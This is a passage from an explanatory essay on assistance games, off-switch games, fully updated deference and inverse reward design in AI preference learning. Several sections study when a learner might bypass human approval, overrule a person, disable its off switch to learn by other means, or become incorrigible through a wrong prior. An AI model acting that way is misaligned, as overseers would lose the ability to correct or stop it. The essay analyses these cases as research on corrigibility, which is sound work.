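θ* and θ̃ are the parameters of the true and inferred rewards. The term on the right measures how badly the model predicts the person's actions, averaged over the situations the person visits. The constant c comes from an assumption called strong log-concavity. Roughly, once increasing a reward parameter has made an action less attractive, increasing it further must not make the action more attractive again. For example, someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla should not switch to vanilla because chocolate gets even better. Many ordinary biases seem to meet this condition, but Hong and colleagues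 give a simple navigation task where it fails.

| | Hong and colleagues' bound | Skalse and Abate's 2024 theorems |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards that fit the data best | Exactly one | Possibly many |
| Distance between rewards | Difference in parameters | Difference in how they rank policies |
| How behaviour depends on the reward | Log-concave | No such condition |
| Guarantee | Average error shrinks with the model's error | None, however small the model's error |

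In the discount example, an inferred loss of 1,102 is only about 1% above the true loss of 1,090, so the parameters are close, but the best decision is different.

A bound that shrinks with the model's error can still be too loose to be useful. For a task with two actions and rewards of at most 1, Hong and colleagues' formula gives a limit of 4.4 on the prediction error when the model's discount factor is set to 0.90 and the true value is 0.91. By comparison, a model that gives each action a 50% chance has an error of only 0.69 when the person always takes the same action.

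The experiments are more encouraging than these numbers. Hong and colleagues simulated people who underestimated the chance of slipping in a grid world, or who cared too little about the future. They also collected games of Lunar Lander from ten people, who often misjudged gravity and crashed before reaching the landing pad. As the learner's model moved from near-perfect play towards how these people actually played, its estimate of the reward improved steadily, with no sudden large errors.

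Each of these tasks had one unknown number, either the value of a goal or the position of the landing pad. A single best estimate is plausible in that case, but much less plausible for a neural network with millions of parameters. The results therefore support working on better human models most clearly when the reward is simple and the data identify it well.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a guarantee for new environments under a different condition. It assumes that one reward, close to the true one, explains the person's softmax choices in every environment considered. The inferred reward then works about as well in new environments as the person performs, apart from error due to limited data. This covers somebody who is slightly mistaken about the goal, though the mistake also worsens the learner's performance. The walker who believes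 that the road is closed falls outside the guarantee, because no reward close to a preference for speed would make the park path the better route.

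## Deciding whether to act, wait for approval or accept being switched off

A learner that may have misread a person can act on its best estimate, propose an action and wait for an answer, or let the person switch it off. On the first morning with the bridge shut, leaving the choice to the walker was worth about 1.7 points. But that calculation assumed the walker would choose well and that the learner's range of values for the scenery was right. Without these assumptions, waiting can be worse than acting, and researchers disagree about how much the learner's uncertainty then protects people.

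### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define an assistance game between a human H and a learner R (for "robot") by the list

$$M = \langle S,\ \{A^H, A^R\},\ T,\ \{\Theta, R\},\ P_0,\ \gamma \rangle.$$

The states S, transition probabilities T and discount factor γ are those of a Markov decision process, except that the next state depends on both the human's action, from the set $A^H$, and the learner's action, from the set $A^R$. Θ is the set of possible reward parameters θ. For the walker, θ would be the value of the scenery. The reward is $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$, and $P_0$ gives the probability of each combination of starting state and θ.

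The game begins with a state and a value of θ drawn at random from $P_0$. Both players know $P_0$, but only the human sees θ. At every step both players act, see each other's action and receive the same reward. The best pair of strategies has the highest expected discounted total reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that finding this pair is equivalent to solving a planning problem for one agent that cannot observe θ, and that the learner need only keep track of the current state and its probabilities for θ. The proof assumes that the two players can agree on their strategies before the human sees θ, which people and their machines can rarely do.

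The human and the learner receive the same reward, so the human benefits when the learner has a better estimate of θ. A human who knows the learner is watching should therefore sometimes give up a little reward to reveal more about θ.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The learner initially treats every θ from 0 to 1 as equally likely. It watches the human make two items, then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

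A person with θ = 0.49 slightly prefers staples. Making two staples is worth 1.02 to them, and making one of each is worth 1. If they make two staples, a learner that assumes they are simply doing their best concludes that θ is somewhere below 0.5, takes the average, 0.25, and makes 90 staples, which are worth 45.9. If they make one of each, the learner concludes that θ is 0.5 and makes 50 of each, which are worth 50. By making one of each, the person gives up 0.02 from their own items and gains 4.1 from the learner's. Making one of each is the better choice for anyone whose θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55.

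Hadfield-Menell and colleagues measured the difference on a larger problem, using a simulated grid. A demonstrator steered a robot for half the available time, and the robot then steered itself using a reward inferred by Ziebart's maximum-entropy method. In one example they illustrate, an expert demonstrator went straight to the most rewarding spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little beyond that spot's location. A teaching demonstrator visited both rewarding areas. The researchers repeated the comparison with 500 random rewards.

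| Features in the reward | Regret after expert demonstration | Regret after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 11.3 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 16.1 | 4.3 |

With ten features, regret fell by almost three quarters, but the error in the inferred weights fell only from 15.3 to 13.3. Teaching seems mainly to have corrected the errors that affected where the robot went.

The teachers here were algorithms that knew exactly how the robot would interpret them, whereas a real person would have to guess. Still, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues advise designers to expect experienced users to teach the robot. Most of the methods described so far assume instead that people act as they would if no robot were learning from them.

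### Expecting to be taught

If people use their actions to teach, a learner can learn more from those actions by taking the teaching into account. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) shows that a learner that does not do this can leave a person unable to correct it at all.

In their example, a person and a robot take turns adding blocks to a stack of two. The person wants either a wide shape, with both remaining blocks beside the stack, or a tall shape, with one on top and the other beside it.

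Suppose the robot starts with a probability of 20% for the wide shape, which the person wants, and the person places a block at the side. Someone building the wide shape alone would always do this. Someone building the tall shape alone would do it half the time, because the order of the two blocks doesn't matter. The action therefore doubles the odds for the wide shape from 1:4 to 1:2, raising its probability to 33%. The robot still considers the tall shape more likely, so it puts the last block on top. If the person had started with the top block instead, the robot would have added the side block and finished the same wrong shape. Whenever the robot starts with a probability below one-third for the wide shape, no move by the person gets it built. Assuming a more rational person doesn't help, because the calculation already assumes that the person chooses perfectly.

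A robot that expects the person to teach it reasons one step further. A person who wanted the tall shape should start with the top, which leaves no doubt about the goal, because the robot might respond to a side block by adding a second one. The robot therefore concludes that a side block means the wide shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this one round of reasoning gives the best possible pair of strategies when every goal has its own signal and the person loses nothing by signalling. The computing time grows only with the number of goals times the number of actions on each side.

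The proof applies to people in the limit of perfect rationality, and the only test is this simulated block-building task. Someone who wants the tall shape and isn't thinking about the robot will place a side block half the time, and the robot will then confidently build the wide one. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac acknowledge that earlier researchers doubted such robots for this reason, but reply that such a robot gives people more control because it responds more strongly to what they do, whether or not its model is accurate. That is persuasive for users who know the convention, but when the robot misreads anyone else's action, responding more strongly makes the mistake bigger.

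### The cost of finding good strategies

In most assistance games, the human can't signal a preference unmistakably and without giving anything up. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues ask how well a human and an assistant can do over many rounds if they start with no agreed code and the preferences may change between rounds. In each round, the human sees the current preference and acts, and then the assistant responds. The assistant doesn't see the preference, but it receives the reward the pair earned in the round, which gives it a source of correction that the walker's trip planner lacks.

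Ananthakrishnan and colleagues compare their algorithms with the best fixed pair of policies that anyone could have picked with hindsight. With ten possible preferences and ten actions for each player, there are $10^{20}$ such pairs. The algorithms run in polynomial time and earn at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best pair's reward, minus a shortfall per round that shrinks towards zero. The researchers also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless the complexity classes RP and NP are equal, which few complexity theorists expect.

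These are worst-case figures, so a particular task may be much easier. The guarantee also requires the assistant to adapt quickly while the human follows an algorithm that seldom changes what each action means, and real users have not committed to following one.

### AssistanceZero

Laidlaw and colleagues studied a far larger game than earlier work, which had at most about 20 possible goals. Their assistant helps a player build a house in the block-building video game Minecraft, but it cannot see the plan. The house occupies a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 places, and each place can hold one of ten block types (counting air), so there are more than $10^{400}$ possible goals. A correct placement or removal earns 1 point and an incorrect one loses 1.

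A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, PPO, did poorly. Early in training, most of the assistant's placements were wrong, so it learned to place almost nothing. Rewarding it only for its own actions helped a little, but Laidlaw and colleagues warn that such an assistant could earn more reward by preventing the player from acting.

AssistanceZero separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. It adapts AlphaZero, the program that mastered chess and Go by searching through possible sequences of moves. AlphaZero can search because it is given the rules and the scoring. In an assistance game, the score depends on the hidden goal, and what happens next depends on the human. AssistanceZero therefore trains a network to predict both from the history of play, and uses those predictions to search.

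| With a simulated player | House completed | Player's placements and removals | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

Training needs a simulated player, which means choosing a model of human behavior. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people building houses over 18 sessions and compared eight models with the recordings. Models that pursued the reward almost optimally predicted people's actions badly and built much faster than people did. Those that copied the recordings predicted well, but small errors accumulated and made them build too slowly. The best compromise used a policy copied from the recordings to guide a search for reward.

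Laidlaw and colleagues used that simulated player to compare AssistanceZero with two assistants trained more like today's language models. The first learned to predict what a builder would do next, as a code-completion tool does. The second was a version of the first, trained further to imitate an expert human assistant. Each saved the player about 4 or 5 actions out of 245, while AssistanceZero saved about 65. They did not test RLHF, which they considered hard to apply because people can't easily judge a single action, such as a step to the left, in isolation.

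Real players then tested the assistants by building the same house several times under different conditions. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 on average on a five-point scale, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for an expert human. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when they built alone. Players were impressed by how it responded to corrections. For example, when it had built a wall too high and the player broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others.

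This is good evidence that a learner can act usefully under enormous uncertainty about a goal. But the designers knew the goal of every training game, so they could correct the network's guesses millions of times before it played with a real person. No such answers exist for people's wider preferences. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that developers could train a chatbot in a similar way by giving a simulated user a hidden task and having another language model judge whether the chatbot completed it. The result would then depend on how well the written tasks, the simulated user and the judge represent real people.

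### The off-switch game

A player who breaks a block overrules the assistant after it has acted. But some actions can't be undone, so the assistant has to decide beforehand whether to give the person a chance to stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) reduces this to a single choice.

The learner is considering an action that is worth U to the human, compared with 0 if the learner is off. The human knows U, but the learner has only a probability distribution over it. The learner can act at once, bypassing the off switch. It can announce the action and wait for the human to either let it proceed or switch it off. Or it can switch itself off.

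| Learner's choice | Human would switch it off | Human would let it proceed |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | U | U |
| Announce and wait | 0 | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

Let π(U) be the probability that the human lets an action of value U go ahead. The learner's incentive to wait is the expected value of waiting minus that of the better alternative:

$$\Delta = E[\pi(U)\,U] - \max\{E[U],\, 0\}$$

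A faultless human approves an action exactly when U is at least 0, so waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)]. Since max(U, 0) is never below U or 0, its average is never below E[U] or 0, and Δ is never negative. If the learner gives any probability, however small, to both positive and negative values of U, Δ is strictly positive and waiting is the only best choice. This is the paper's Theorem 1.

The result depends on the human's decision being related to U. Suppose instead that something unrelated, such as lightning, switches the learner off with a fixed probability. The value of waiting is then a weighted average of E[U] and 0, which can't exceed the larger of the two, so the learner gains nothing by allowing itself to be switched off this way.

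### When the person can be wrong

Suppose the trip planner could book the walker a non-refundable weekend in the mountains. The weekend is worth +10 to them with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3. Booking it at once has an expected value of 7 − 6 = 1, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the planner asks first and the walker never errs, the planner books the weekend only when it is worth +10, so asking has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 = 7.

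Now let the walker give the wrong answer with probability e, whichever kind of weekend it is. Asking is then worth

$$0.7 \times 10\,(1-e) - 0.3 \times 20\,e = 7 - 13e.$$

This is more than 1 as long as e is below 6/13, or about 46%. The planner should ask even a person who is only slightly more reliable than a coin toss, because it has so little information of its own.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) extends this calculation to any distribution of U and lets the error rate depend on whether the action is good. If the walker refuses a fraction $e_+$ of good weekends and accepts a fraction $e_-$ of bad ones, asking is worth $7(1 - e_+) - 6e_-$. A walker who accepts every good weekend and nine out of ten bad ones is still worth asking, and so is one who refuses every bad weekend and no more than six out of seven good ones.

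Hadfield-Menell and colleagues work out the case in which the learner's uncertainty about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². For any smooth π, such a distribution satisfies

$$E[U\,\pi(U)] = \mu\,E[\pi(U)] + \sigma^2\,E[\pi'(U)],$$

where π′ is the slope of π. Substituting this into the formula for Δ gives their Theorem 2,

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,E[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\,\Pr(C),$$

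in which C is the event that the human overrules the learner's best guess. The second term is what being overruled would cost if it had nothing to do with U, as with the lightning. The first is the benefit of the human's being more willing to approve better actions, and it grows with the learner's variance. For a human who follows softmax choice, $\pi(U) = 1/(1 + e^{-\beta U})$ and the slope is βπ(1 − π).

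For example, when μ is 1 and the standard deviation is 10, the incentive to wait is about 3.5 for a faultless person and about 3.4 for a softmax chooser with β = 1. When the standard deviation is 1, the incentive falls to 0.08 for the faultless person and −0.13 for the softmax chooser, so the learner does better to act without asking the softmax chooser. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch, because the car has little doubt about what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge.

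In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a learner was most useful when its uncertainty matched what the evidence justified. The simulated designer knew how preferences vary among customers. Programming the learner to be more uncertain than the evidence justified made it wait more often but reduced its value to the customer, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose among.

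A learner with too little uncertainty about a person's preferences defers too rarely. Benavoli and colleagues simulated 1,000 learners that each received 30 noisy comparisons from a person and then had to act, do nothing or defer. Learners that kept only a single best estimate of the person's preferences never deferred. Learners that also tracked their uncertainty, even approximately, sometimes deferred. Benavoli and colleagues compare the single estimate to an ordinary neural network. A standard reward model in RLHF is similar, because it returns a score with no indication of how reliable it is.

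### Costly questions, private information and incomparable options

Even a faultless person may not be worth asking every time. In the example, asking the faultless walker gains 6 points over booking at once, so asking is worthwhile only if the penalty for interrupting is less than 6 points. Benavoli and colleagues prove that if asking carries any penalty, a learner with no uncertainty should never ask, even if the person always answers correctly. They advise people who value the off switch not to penalise a machine for sending them messages.

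A person can also reason perfectly and still choose badly because they lack a fact that the learner has. Suppose the trip planner has narrowed the value of the scenery to between 10 and 20, and has just received a notice that the bridge is shut. The road is better under every reward the planner still considers possible. The walker hasn't seen the notice and asks for the park path. If the planner defers, the walk is worth −25 instead of −20. The planner also learns nothing more about the scenery's value from the walker's choice, because anyone who valued it between 10 and 20 and thought the bridge was open would choose the path.

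For the learner, this kind of ignorance has the same effect as error, so it counts towards e even though nothing is wrong with the person's judgement. Telling the walker about the bridge makes their choice informative again, but only if the planner can explain what it has found in the time available and the walker believes it. A learner that knows many things its users don't will often have a reason to overrule them.

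An off switch is worth keeping even if the learner knows the human's reward exactly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the learner might still need correcting, because the human might know a fact about the world that it has missed.

These calculations all put every outcome on one scale. Benavoli and colleagues also consider people who can't rank two options. In one version, the person can't distinguish options whose values are within some limit of each other, and accepts either. Waiting then has a set of possible values, each reduced by a small penalty for the vague answer. A cautious learner waits only if the lowest value in the set is at least as good as acting or doing nothing, while a more permissive one uses the highest value instead. If the learner already knows the values of both options and they are too close for the person to tell apart, it decides for itself under either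 rule.

In another version, the person has several values that they don't trade off, such as time and scenery. One option beats another only if it is better by the relevant combination of these values, and often neither does. The earlier results still hold wherever there is a clear winner. For example, if the person is faultless and the learner is uncertain, no alternative clearly beats waiting. Where there is no winner, the theory doesn't determine what the learner should do. Benavoli and colleagues expect that the learner would defer more often, since several values are harder to estimate than one, but they do not prove this.

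### What happens as the learner becomes confident

Return to the weekend in the mountains, and suppose that the planner has watched the walker for longer and is now 99% sure that the trip is worth +10. Booking at once is worth 9.9 − 0.2 = 9.7. Asking is worth 9.9 − 10.1e, so it pays only if the walker errs less than 2% of the time. In general, for a gain G with probability p and a loss L otherwise, and a learner that would rather act than stop, the limit is

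$$e < \frac{(1-p)\,L}{p\,G + (1-p)\,L}.$$

The limit falls towards zero as p approaches 1, almost entirely because people sometimes refuse good weekends. A person who refuses just 3% of good weekends isn't worth asking, even if they also refuse every bad one, whereas someone who accepts every good weekend is still worth asking even if they accept most of the bad ones. A confident learner therefore has most reason to bypass people who tend to refuse.

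The same arithmetic affects how the learner interprets a refusal. Suppose the walker, who errs 5% of the time, says no. A planner that initially gave the trip a 70% chance of being good lowers that to 11% and cancels the trip. A planner that started at 99% lowers its estimate to 84%, with an expected value of about 5, and concludes that the walker has probably made a mistake.

A long-running objection to relying on an AI's uncertainty is what Eliezer Yudkowsky and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) call the *problem of fully updated deference*. The objection is that an AI would usually do better to learn its ideal target by observing people than to let them shut it down, even if they know something about the target that it doesn't. Once it has learned all it can, it has no further reason to defer.

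Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a related limit. Their model assumes that the human's decision about the switch is the only source of information about U. If there are other sources, a learner may do best to disable the switch, find out what it needs to know and then decide. In the 70% example, asking a walker who errs 10% of the time is worth 5.7. If the planner can settle the question by reading the walker's diary, it gets 7 and no longer needs the walker's permission.

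Restating the argument, the forum post *Am I understanding the problem of fully updated deference correctly?* argues that learning what people want is the easy step, because it only requires knowing more about the world, and even a permanently misaligned AI would find that knowledge useful. The harder step is making sure that the AI has the right target to begin with, and on this view, uncertainty about human preferences does not accomplish that.

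Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) presents the objection as MIRI's reply to Russell's research centre at Berkeley. Its example is an AI that is supposed to optimise human preferences but plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour, and is unsure only about the colour. The AI might ask about colours and accept every correction, but if every reward it considers possible includes the paperclips, no answer can persuade it not to make them.

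### Wrong priors and the case for obedience

The paperclip story combines two problems. The first is that learning removes uncertainty, and the second is that the learner may be certain of something false from the start because its designers left the truth out of its prior or its list of possible rewards. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) constructs examples of the second problem, in which a programming error in the set of possible rewards removes the learner's incentive to obey a shutdown command.

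In the weekend example, such an error might leave out the possibility of −20. The planner is then sure of +10, and a refusal cannot change that, because Bayes' rule never raises a probability of zero. If the person sometimes errs, the planner's best choice is to book the trip.

Defenders of the uncertainty approach can reply that although a learner defers less as it grows more confident, it also loses less by acting without asking, provided its confidence is justified. If the chance of a good weekend really is 99%, booking without asking scores on average only 0.2 points less than asking a person who never errs, and more than asking a person who errs 5% of the time.

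They can also point out that full updating is harder than it sounds. Even unlimited recordings can leave several rewards possible. In the earlier example, the probability that the walker wanted scenery never rose above 82% while the learner allowed that the walker might have a false belief about the road. A learner that accurately represented these ambiguities would keep some reason to ask, especially in new situations.

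The reply is sound only if the walker decides "rightly". If the walker is wrong 5% of the time, a planner that is 99% sure, and whose confidence is well calibrated, will make fewer mistakes by booking at once than by always asking and obeying.

| Actual chance that the trip is good | Book at once | Ask and obey |
|---|---|---|
| 99%, as the planner estimates | 9.7 | 9.4 |
| 70% | 1.0 | 6.35 |

Booking at once, ignoring the walker, gains about 0.3 points if the planner's confidence is justified and loses more than 5 if the actual chance is 70%. It is the better bet only if the probability that the correct figure is 99%, rather than 70%, is at least 95%. A learner that could represent this doubt about itself would include it in its estimate and no longer be 99% sure. A learner with a wrong prior can't represent the doubt, so its designers would have to make it cautious in some other way.

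The main argument for plain obedience over inference is that it doesn't require the learner to have the right list of rewards, only a person who makes reasonably good decisions. Obedience is the worse policy when the person is a poor judge, and the toddler in the car is an extreme case. At an error rate above 46%, even the planner that starts at 70% does better by ignoring the person's answer.

Carey argues for systems that follow shutdown commands under weaker assumptions, such as that one small verified module is implemented correctly, rather than an entire prior and set of rewards. He also finds problems with the simple ways of guaranteeing this within this framework. Wängberg and colleagues list three approaches that don't rely on uncertainty: making an AI indifferent to being shut down, preventing it from learning that shutdown is possible, and making it prefer to be shut down. Each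 has an obvious drawback. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, earlier work on indifference produced at best a robot indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off, so it has no positive reason to keep the switch working.

### Russell's view in October 2026

Russell, whose three principles inspired much of this work, now openly doubts the usual description of the goal. In autumn 2026 OpenAI dropped a model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra, after tests showed that the model was deceptive and otherwise misaligned. Russell commented in The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible* that it was "about time".

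According to InternetUA's Ukrainian news report on the interview, *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026) ("Fully aligning AI with human interests is impossible"), Russell said people imagine that the only solution is a machine that is perfectly aligned with them and knows exactly what they want, which he called unattainable. He regrets introducing the term "value alignment" in 2014. He also thinks it is a mistake to treat alignment as something developers do once before leaving the system to run by itself.

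Russell's example was King Midas, who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold, and whose food and family then turned to gold too. A robot that can only move around a laboratory can safely take literal instructions because its designers can foresee most of what it might do, but a powerful system in the wider world cannot. Russell also criticised a proposal by Anthropic's leaders to slow AI development, and called instead for governments to require certification before release, as they do for passenger aircraft.

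This position is consistent with assistance games, which Russell helped to invent, because they let the learner keep correcting its estimate. But the learner still needs a reasonable model of how people respond and a prior that includes the true reward. If designers get these wrong, as in Carey's scenarios, further interaction may not correct the errors.

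## Acting where no human feedback is available

The last section assumed the learner could ask a person. Often it can't, because the person is asleep, has left the system running on its own, or has never faced the situation and has no opinion about it. The learner can then rely only on its prior and on what its reward estimate implies about cases the evidence doesn't cover.

The estimated reward for something the learner has had no feedback on depends on how the designer represented the reward. Suppose the pond in the park freezes, opening a shortcut that saves three minutes, and the trip planner has never received feedback about ice. If the planner keeps a separate number for each kind of surface, its number for ice is still the one the designer started with, which may well be zero. If it scores surfaces by flatness and gradient, it will rate the pond highly because the ice is flat and level.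 A neural network will also produce a number, with no sign that it is a guess.

### What silence can mean

A person who says nothing about an action may approve of it, may not have been looking, or may have looked but been unable to tell whether it was right. Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, built a model of trainers that shows how much the reason for the silence matters. Their motivating example is dog training. Many trainers give treats for good behaviour and rarely punish, so a missing treat means the dog got it wrong.

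In the model, a trainer misjudges an action with probability ε. They then say nothing with probability $\mu_+$ if they think the action was right, and with probability $\mu_-$ if they think it was wrong. The chances of silence are therefore

$$P(\text{silence} \mid \text{right}) = (1-\varepsilon)\mu_+ + \varepsilon\mu_-, \qquad P(\text{silence} \mid \text{wrong}) = \varepsilon\mu_+ + (1-\varepsilon)\mu_-.$$

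Suppose ε is 10%, and trainers skip 90% of the comments of the kind they dislike making and 10% of all others. The last column below is calculated from even prior odds that the action was right.

| Situation | Silence after a right action | Silence after a wrong action | Probability of "right" after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trainer mostly punishes | 82% | 18% | 82% |
| Trainer mostly rewards | 18% | 82% | 18% |
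| Trainer comments on both | 10% | 10% | 50% |
| Nobody is watching | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Trainer mostly punishes but can only guess (ε = 50%) | 50% | 50% | 50% |

If no trainer is present, or the trainer can't judge the action, silence is equally likely whether the action was right or wrong, so the learner should not change its estimate. A learner that wrongly assumes a trainer would point out mistakes will assign a 99% probability to an action being right after three silences, even if the action is wrong.

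Few of the trainers that Loftin and colleagues studied used silence to mean approval. In 227 sessions with volunteers, 125 trainers mostly rewarded, 93 gave feedback on both correct and incorrect actions, and only 6 mostly punished. Some of the volunteers came from dog-training groups, which may partly explain why so many mostly rewarded. In 519 later sessions with paid online workers, 446 trainers gave feedback on both correct and incorrect actions, and 4 mostly punished.

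An experiment with Pac-Man seems to suggest the opposite. In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015) asked 26 people to judge recorded moves, and on average they gave no feedback on 30% of them. A learner that took silence as approval did better than one that took it as criticism, even when the experimenters had told the teachers that silence would count as criticism. But the recorded moves were better than random ones, and a learner that received "good" for every move also beat one that received "bad" for every move. Cederborg and colleagues accept that this contributed to the result, so the result is weak evidence about what the teachers meant by their silence.

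The teachers' feedback became less useful when the experimenters told them that silence would count as approval. The learner averaged 447 and 371 on the two boards, compared with 462 and 413 when teachers had no instructions about silence.

A builder who doesn't know the trainer's habits can have the learner ignore silence, which avoids misreading it but discards any information it contains. Loftin and colleagues' second algorithm tries to infer the habits. Where explicit feedback has shown which action is right, the learner can count how often the trainer stayed silent after right and wrong actions. In their user studies, learners that allowed for trainers' habits needed less feedback than methods that treat praise and blame as numerical rewards. The inference still fails if the trainer leaves the room and the learner doesn't notice.

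In *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025) record a missing reward as a separate symbol, ⊥, rather than as zero. They do this because the task stays the same when a supervisor leaves, and the supervisor would still give the same rewards if present. Recording zero would mislead a planner when rewards are negative. If it records −20 for a watched trip by road and 0 for an unwatched trip through a bog, it will choose the bog and continue to prefer unwatched options.

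### Written rewards and unseen ground

Designers also leave things out when they write a reward by hand. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, propose that a robot should treat a written reward as evidence about the true reward, and only in the environment its designer had in mind. They call the written version a proxy. Their assumption is that designers tend to write proxies that produce good behaviour in the training environment, as judged by the true reward:

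$$P(\tilde w \mid w, \tilde M) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, w^\top \tilde\phi\big)$$

Here $\tilde w$ is the proxy, w is a candidate for the true weights, and $\tilde M$ is the training environment. The vector $\tilde\phi$ lists the feature totals that a robot following the proxy collects there on average. This is softmax choice again, with proxies as the options and β as the designer's skill at writing them. Bayes' rule then gives

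$$P(w \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \propto \frac{\exp(\beta\, w^\top \tilde\phi)}{\sum_{\tilde w'} \exp(\beta\, w^\top \tilde\phi')}\, P(w),$$

where the sum covers every proxy the designer might have written.

Suppose the training environment contains no lava. The lava total is then zero in $\tilde\phi$ and for every alternative proxy, so the lava weight drops out of both the numerator and the denominator. As long as the prior treats the lava weight as independent of the other weights, the robot's beliefs about lava don't change from the prior, whatever number the designer wrote for lava.

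The same reasoning applies to the pond. The designer tested the trip planner in summer, so its written reward provides no evidence about ice. Suppose the prior gives ice a 90% chance of being harmless and a 10% chance of losing the walker 50 points. Crossing saves 3 points. A planner that treats the missing entry for ice as zero predicts a gain of 3 points, but one that keeps its uncertainty calculates an expected value of 3 − 0.1 × 50 = −2 points and goes around. Crossing would be worthwhile only if the chance of harm were below 6%.

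Computing the sum over alternative proxies means solving a planning problem for each one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two shortcuts. One uses a random sample of proxies. The other takes the behaviour that the actual proxy produces in the training environment, treats it as β demonstrations by a person, and applies Ziebart's maximum-entropy method. β is set higher when the designer is assumed to be more reliable, so the same behaviour counts as more demonstrations.

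They tested both on simulated grid maps called Lavaland. The robot had to reach a target quickly while keeping off the grass. Its training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and its test map also contained 5% lava. The experimenters measured how often the robot entered lava.

In the simplest version, the robot had a separate feature for lava, but the designer had no reason to set its weight. In another, two sensors gave matching readings for every surface during training, but at test time one read lava as the target and the other read it as grass. A robot that took the proxy literally could head for the lava. The robot that inferred a range of rewards allowed for the designer having meant either sensor, so it went to the target that both identified.

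The harder versions had no lava feature. The robot received 50 noisy measurements of each square, and the designer fitted a reward to examples of target, dirt and grass. When the reward was a linear function of the raw measurements, inverse reward design worked about as well as in the simple versions. When the designer first trained a classifier to label each square as one of the three known surfaces, every method did much worse, because the classifier assigned lava to one of those categories before the robot could consider possible rewards for it.

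Robots that used inverse reward design entered lava less often than robots that took the proxy reward literally. This supports the central idea, but the proxies came from a program rather than from human designers, whose omissions may follow patterns that the model doesn't capture. The method also fails if the set of candidate rewards contains nothing close to the true one.

Demonstrations create a similar problem when the learner overestimates what a person could have done. In simulations reported in *I Know What You Meant* (2020), people steered towards a goal past lava they could see only at close range. Robots that assumed people could have given any demonstration took more risks than robots that assumed people had fewer options. Not taking a safer route isn't evidence that someone didn't mind the danger if they couldn't see or manage that route.

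### Caution and its price

Keeping the uncertainty is useful only if the planner uses it. As the first section explained, maximising expected reward means planning with the average reward, which ignores how widely the possible rewards vary. Suppose the pond's reward is 0 with probability 0.8, −50 with probability 0.1 and +50 with probability 0.1, perhaps because the walker loves skating. The average is zero, so the planner crosses to gain 3, just as it would if it had treated the missing entry as zero.

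Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had their robot sample candidate rewards and choose the route with the best worst-case outcome across them. This method keeps the walker off the ice, but it would do so even if the chance of harm were one in a thousand and crossing were worth 2.95 points on average. They note that the robot would avoid a giant pot of gold for the same reason it avoids lava.

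Planning for the worst case also requires a reference point. Adding a constant to one candidate reward is harmless in ordinary planning, but here it can change which candidate looks worst. If the designer makes the robot's starting position worth zero under every candidate, the robot tends to stay put when the candidates disagree strongly. Stopping is a good default only if waiting is safe, which it isn't for someone halfway across a busy road. In preliminary tests, the robot did better when the reference point was its average behaviour in training, which led it to fall back on familiar kinds of route. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suspect that this worked because the test maps resembled the training maps.

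Kazemipour and colleagues work out the cautious policy for rewards that the learner can never observe. The learner considers every problem consistent with what it can observe, assumes that each unobservable reward takes its lowest possible value, and plans for that case. In their illustration, going right leads to a snake and going up leads to gold bars. Going left leads either to another snake or to a treasure chest worth more than the gold, but the learner can never see which. It therefore assumes the snake and takes the gold, even though it may be missing the chest.

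Assuming the worst too early would stop the learner from discovering rewards that it could observe with a little effort. The algorithm therefore alternates between its cautious plan and a second plan used only to search for such rewards. It provably gets close to the cautious policy after a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, and it learned faster than an earlier method on more than four dozen benchmarks. The guarantee assumes that the supervisor reveals either the true reward or nothing.

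Caution doesn't help the learner choose between actions if it can observe no reward anywhere, a case that *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) describes as hopeless. A cautious learner then assigns every action the lowest value, so all policies tie. For caution to help, the learner needs some earlier human evidence about which alternatives are safe.

### Waiting for a correction

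A learner can also act on its best guess and wait for someone to object. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) introduced the surprise protocol described in the first section. Each task has its own known reward, such as one for completing a parking manoeuvre, and the human adds a private reward that stays the same across tasks, such as one for courtesy to other drivers. A surprise occurs when the learner's policy falls short of the best policy by more than a tolerance ε.

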